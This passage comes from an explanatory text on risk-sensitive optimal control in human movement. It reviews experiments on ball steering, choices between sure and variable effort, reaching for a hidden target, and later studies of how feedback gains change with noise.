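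The gain of a risk-neutral (LQG) controller does not depend on the level of additive noise, while a risk-averse controller's gain rises with it and a risk-seeking controller's gain falls. An experimenter can therefore test for risk sensitivity by exposing the same person to low and high additive noise, keeping the cost the same, and comparing how strongly the person corrects the same deviation. The experiment should vary only additive noise because muscles also produce noise that grows with the force they exert, and even a risk-neutral controller should respond to changes in this force-dependent noise.

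### Steering a ball

Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2010), in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty*, ran this test on six people. A virtual ball took one second to reach a target line 15 cm away. Random forces pushed the ball sideways, and the subject pushed back by moving a handle left or right. The cost of each trial, in points, had one part for the ball's squared distance from the centre of the line at the end and another for the squared force used along the way. The screen showed both parts, and the subjects had to keep their average total low. Because the experimenters set the cost function themselves, they did not have to infer its weights from behaviour.

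The experiment combined two noise levels with two penalties for force, giving four conditions of 350 trials each. An unsteered ball missed the centre by five times as much at the high noise level as at the low one, so the noise variance was 25 times as high. For the endless boat, multiplying θW by 25 to reach 0.49 raises the best gain from 0.627 to 0.987.

Nagengast and colleagues estimated the gains by relating the force at 0.9 seconds to the ball's position and velocity at 0.75 seconds, which allowed the subject 150 milliseconds to react. Position and velocity explained about 81% of the variation in force. The position gain rose significantly with noise in five of the six subjects when the penalty on force was low and in four of the six when it was high. The gain was also lower under the high penalty, as it should be for any optimal controller of this kind.

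The velocity gain did not change significantly, but the theory predicts only a small change. As with the survey boat, the best force depends on the predicted miss, here the position plus the velocity multiplied by the time left. At 0.75 seconds, a quarter of a second was left, so the change in velocity gain, measured in centimetres and seconds, should be only about a quarter of the change in position gain. The subjects' paired changes in position and velocity gain fell close to the line that Nagengast and colleagues obtained by simulating risk-sensitive controllers.

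They also estimated each subject's risk parameter twice, once from the trials with a low penalty on force and once from those with a high penalty. The two estimates were consistent for five of the six subjects.

The split of the total cost between force and error also suggested risk sensitivity. For an LQG controller, this split does not depend on the noise. In the endless boat problem, thrust accounts for 28% of the average cost whatever W is, but for a designer with θ = 0.2 its share rises from 34% at W = 1 to 44% at W = 2. In the experiment, force took a larger share of the cost under high noise for five subjects when the cost of force was low and for four when it was high. This isn't independent evidence, since a higher gain uses more force.

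### Other reasons to correct more

A person who sees the ball imperfectly might correct more in rough conditions without being risk-averse. The more often the ball strays, the more likely it is that an apparent deviation is real rather than a misperception. Nagengast and colleagues simulated a risk-neutral controller with realistic sensory noise and a delay of 150 milliseconds, and its gain barely changed as the ball's motion became noisier. They also considered whether subjects wanted the ball to hit the line at a right angle, but the subjects' steering made such hits less common.

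The physical effort of moving the hand, which the points did not include, is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The experimenters rescaled the link between hand and force so that the hand moved about as far under high noise as under low noise. Moving it therefore took similar effort in both conditions, while the points at stake were about 25 times as high under high noise. A risk-neutral subject who disliked moving the hand would have had more reason to correct under high noise. The handle was easy to move, so this effect may have been small.

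Subjects may also have disliked large misses more than the points implied. Suppose a subject's private cost for a miss is its fourth power. If the expected miss is m and the remaining noise is Gaussian with variance W, the average cost is

E[(m + w)⁴] = m⁴ + 6m²W + 3W²

The middle term makes an expected miss more costly when there is more noise, so a person who minimises this average corrects more as noise increases. An LQG controller that uses the points themselves as its cost does not. The experiment therefore counts against the standard model with quadratic costs, but it doesn't establish that people apply an exponential to the total. Nagengast and colleagues point out that earlier pointing experiments suggested a private cost that levels off for large errors, which would encourage risk-seeking instead.

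They also accept that their subjects may have distrusted their own model of the noise, which can produce the same steering as risk aversion. The subjects had to learn the noise from experience. If their doubts faded as they learned, their gains should have fallen during a condition, but the analysis could not show this because it pooled the last 250 trials.

Six people are also too few to estimate how common the behaviour is. If five of six randomly chosen people show an effect, a 95% confidence interval for its frequency in the population runs from about 36% to over 99%.

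### Sure effort or variable effort

Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2011), in *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off*, used physical effort instead of points and had subjects choose between two tasks instead of steering. Subjects who moved left got a sure task, holding the hand 10 cm from the start for 1.5 seconds against a spring-like force. Subjects who moved right had to hit a small target, then hold the hand at a shorter distance if they hit it or a longer one if they missed. The force was proportional to the distance.

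The researchers had measured how much each person's movements scattered, so they could set the chance of a hit by changing the target's size. They held the variance of the distance at one of five levels, from 1 to 24 cm², and looked for the mean distance at which the person chose the two sides equally often.

Fifteen people took part, but the researchers excluded one whose scatter changed sharply during the experiment. Of the other 14, nine were risk-seeking and accepted a higher mean effort when the variance was higher. Three were indistinguishable from risk-neutral, and two were risk-averse.

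The experiment is more informative about the direction of these attitudes than about their strength. The slopes of the subjects' trade-offs between mean and variance correspond to values of θ from −0.92 to 0.40 per centimetre. Fitting the exponential criterion to individual choices gives a narrower range, from −0.215 to 0.17. The two methods rank the subjects similarly, with a correlation of 0.91.

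These figures assume that effort feels proportional to force. *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort* (2021) cites evidence that people's sensitivity to force is nearly quadratic. On a quadratic scale, an even gamble between 5 and 15 cm is worse on average than a sure 10 cm, because the mean square is 125 instead of 100. Someone who accepts that gamble would then be even more risk-seeking than the analysis implies. But in the 2011 data, a linear scale fitted the choices better than a quadratic one.

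### Prospect theory

In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people distort probabilities and judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Every outcome in the 2011 experiment was a loss because it required effort. Nagengast and colleagues gave a distance x the value −x^α and replaced a probability p with the weight exp(−(−ln p)^γ). When α is below 1, each extra centimetre matters less than the one before, which favours gambling.

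They compared this model with the exponential criterion and with risk neutrality, using two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. Lower scores are better.

| Model | BIC | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 6256.1 | 6163.2 |
| Exponential criterion | 6156.2 | 5970.6 |
| Prospect theory | 6293.9 | 6015.4 |

The exponential model scored best on both measures. Prospect theory scored better than risk neutrality only on AIC, which penalises extra parameters less heavily than the other score does. The average γ was 1.51, which gives a 10% chance a weight of only 3%, whereas in choices about money people usually give small probabilities too much weight.

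Braun and colleagues review a 2009 experiment by Wu, Delgado and Maloney that is less favourable to the exponential. It used a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais discovered. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first pair with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so an expected-utility maximiser can't have both preferences.

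Wu and colleagues built choices of this kind from targets of different sizes and found such reversals in pointing as well as in ordinary gambles. An exponential disutility can't produce these reversals for any value of θ. The 2011 experiment included no such choices, so the exponential's better scores there don't resolve the objection.

In the 2009 experiment, subjects also chose the riskier option more often when pointing than when facing equivalent gambles over money. They valued money similarly in both tasks but distorted probabilities in opposite directions.

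### Averse in one task, seeking in another

Most subjects were risk-averse in the ball task and risk-seeking in the effort task. Nagengast and colleagues suggest that people are overconfident about noise in their own movements, which determined the outcomes in the effort task, but pessimistic about external noise, such as the forces on the ball.

Overconfidence could explain the effort results by itself only if it were considerable. A typical subject accepted about 0.1 cm of extra mean distance for each cm² of variance, or 2.4 cm at the highest level. If the true chance of a hit was one half, the two distances at that level differed by about 10 cm. A risk-neutral person would accept the extra 2.4 cm only if they believed the chance of a hit was about 75%. The subjects had practised hitting targets for 200 trials, so an error that large seems unlikely. *Sub-optimality in motor planning is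 not improved by explicit observation* (2019) also reports that people's planning did not improve when they could see how variable their own movements were.

### Reaching for a hidden target

A third experiment doesn't fit the explanation based on the source of the noise. Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Risk-Sensitivity in Bayesian Sensorimotor Integration*, asked six people to pass through a target halfway along a reach. The target's sideways position varied randomly. Subjects saw the target clearly, saw a brief blurred version or did not see it at all. In some blocks of trials, a force then resisted the rest of the movement, more weakly on one side than on the other.

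Suppose the person's information gives the target's position x a mean μ and variance P, and the hand crosses at u. Let a miss cost ½q(u − x)² and the resistance cost au. The part of the certain equivalent that depends on u is

q(u − μ)²/(2(1 − θqP)) + au

and the best crossing point is

u = μ − a/q + aθP

A risk-neutral person shifts towards the easier side by a/q, however uncertain the target is. The last term grows with uncertainty, and for negative θ it adds to this shift.

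When subjects could see the target clearly, they hardly shifted, so a/q was close to zero. Five of the six shifted further towards the easier side as their view of the target got worse. In the formula this is risk-seeking, because they moved as if the target were probably somewhere convenient. But the computer had chosen the target's position, so they were being optimistic about randomness from outside themselves.

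The result depends on the assumption that the cost of a miss is the square of its distance from the target. But subjects heard one tone for a hit and another for a miss, so they may have treated all misses as equally bad. In that case, a risk-neutral person should also lean further towards the easier side when the target could be almost anywhere, because doing so gives up only a small chance of a hit. Grau-Moya and colleagues rule out a risk-neutral explanation with quadratic costs, but not this one.

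### Later experiments

More recent experiments have also found that people respond more strongly in unpredictable conditions, though none of those described here repeats the ball test with an explicit quadratic cost. *Robust control in human reaching movements* (Crevecoeur, Scott and Cluff, 2019) found that people moved faster and with higher feedback gains after a single unexpected disturbance. The paper attributes this to robust control, which guards against disturbances that a person can't model.

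*The nervous system tunes sensorimotor gains when reaching in variable mechanical environments* (Maurus, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) is the study closest to the 2010 test. Participants reached for a target while a robot applied random twists to the elbow. In the second of three experiments, with 28 participants, the twists had a standard deviation of either 1 or 2 newton-metres. On some trials the robot applied a fixed push instead. This push displaced the hand less when participants were used to twists, and least when they were used to the larger ones. In the third experiment, with 26 participants, responses to a sudden jump of the cursor also grew with the size of the twists.

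Risk aversion or distrust of the model would produce an effect in this direction, but an LQG controller with imperfect senses could behave similarly. Rougher conditions make its predictions less reliable, so its Kalman filter gives more weight to each measurement. In the endless boat problem with a sensor error of variance 1, doubling the standard deviation of the pushes raises that weight from 0.618 to 0.828. The immediate thrust in response to a 1-metre jump in the measured position then rises from 0.38 to 0.51 metres, even though the controller is not risk-averse.

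Participants also tensed opposing muscles, which stiffens the arm. *Co-contraction embodies uncertainty* (2024) shows that this can be a good way to reduce variability when conditions are uncertain, and notes that the usual robust-control model does not predict it. But stiffness can't explain the stronger responses to the cursor jumps, because nothing pushed the arm on those trials.

In *Human Steering Control Under Unpredictable Disturbances*, Liu, Cooke and colleagues (2026) had 24 people steer a moving chair to keep a vehicle on roads of three widths. The timing of their steering changed significantly with road width, but the gain did not. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a preference for robustness over efficiency. They did not vary the size of the disturbances, so the result doesn't show whether the gain depends on noise. The result contrasts with the ball task, where people adjusted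 their gain when the penalty for using force changed.

Attitudes to risk within a single task can be quite stable. In *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice* (2016), 15 people practised a timed task for nine days, and those who were risk-seeking or risk-averse at the start generally stayed that way, even though it reduced their winnings. But feedback can change such behaviour. In *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk*, Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe (2026) studied eye movements towards a bar with a rewarded part and a penalised part. People who found out their reward after every movement aimed closer to the best point and were less averse to losses than those who received other kinds of feedback. A risk parameter estimated from someone's movements may therefore partly reflect how well they have learned the task.
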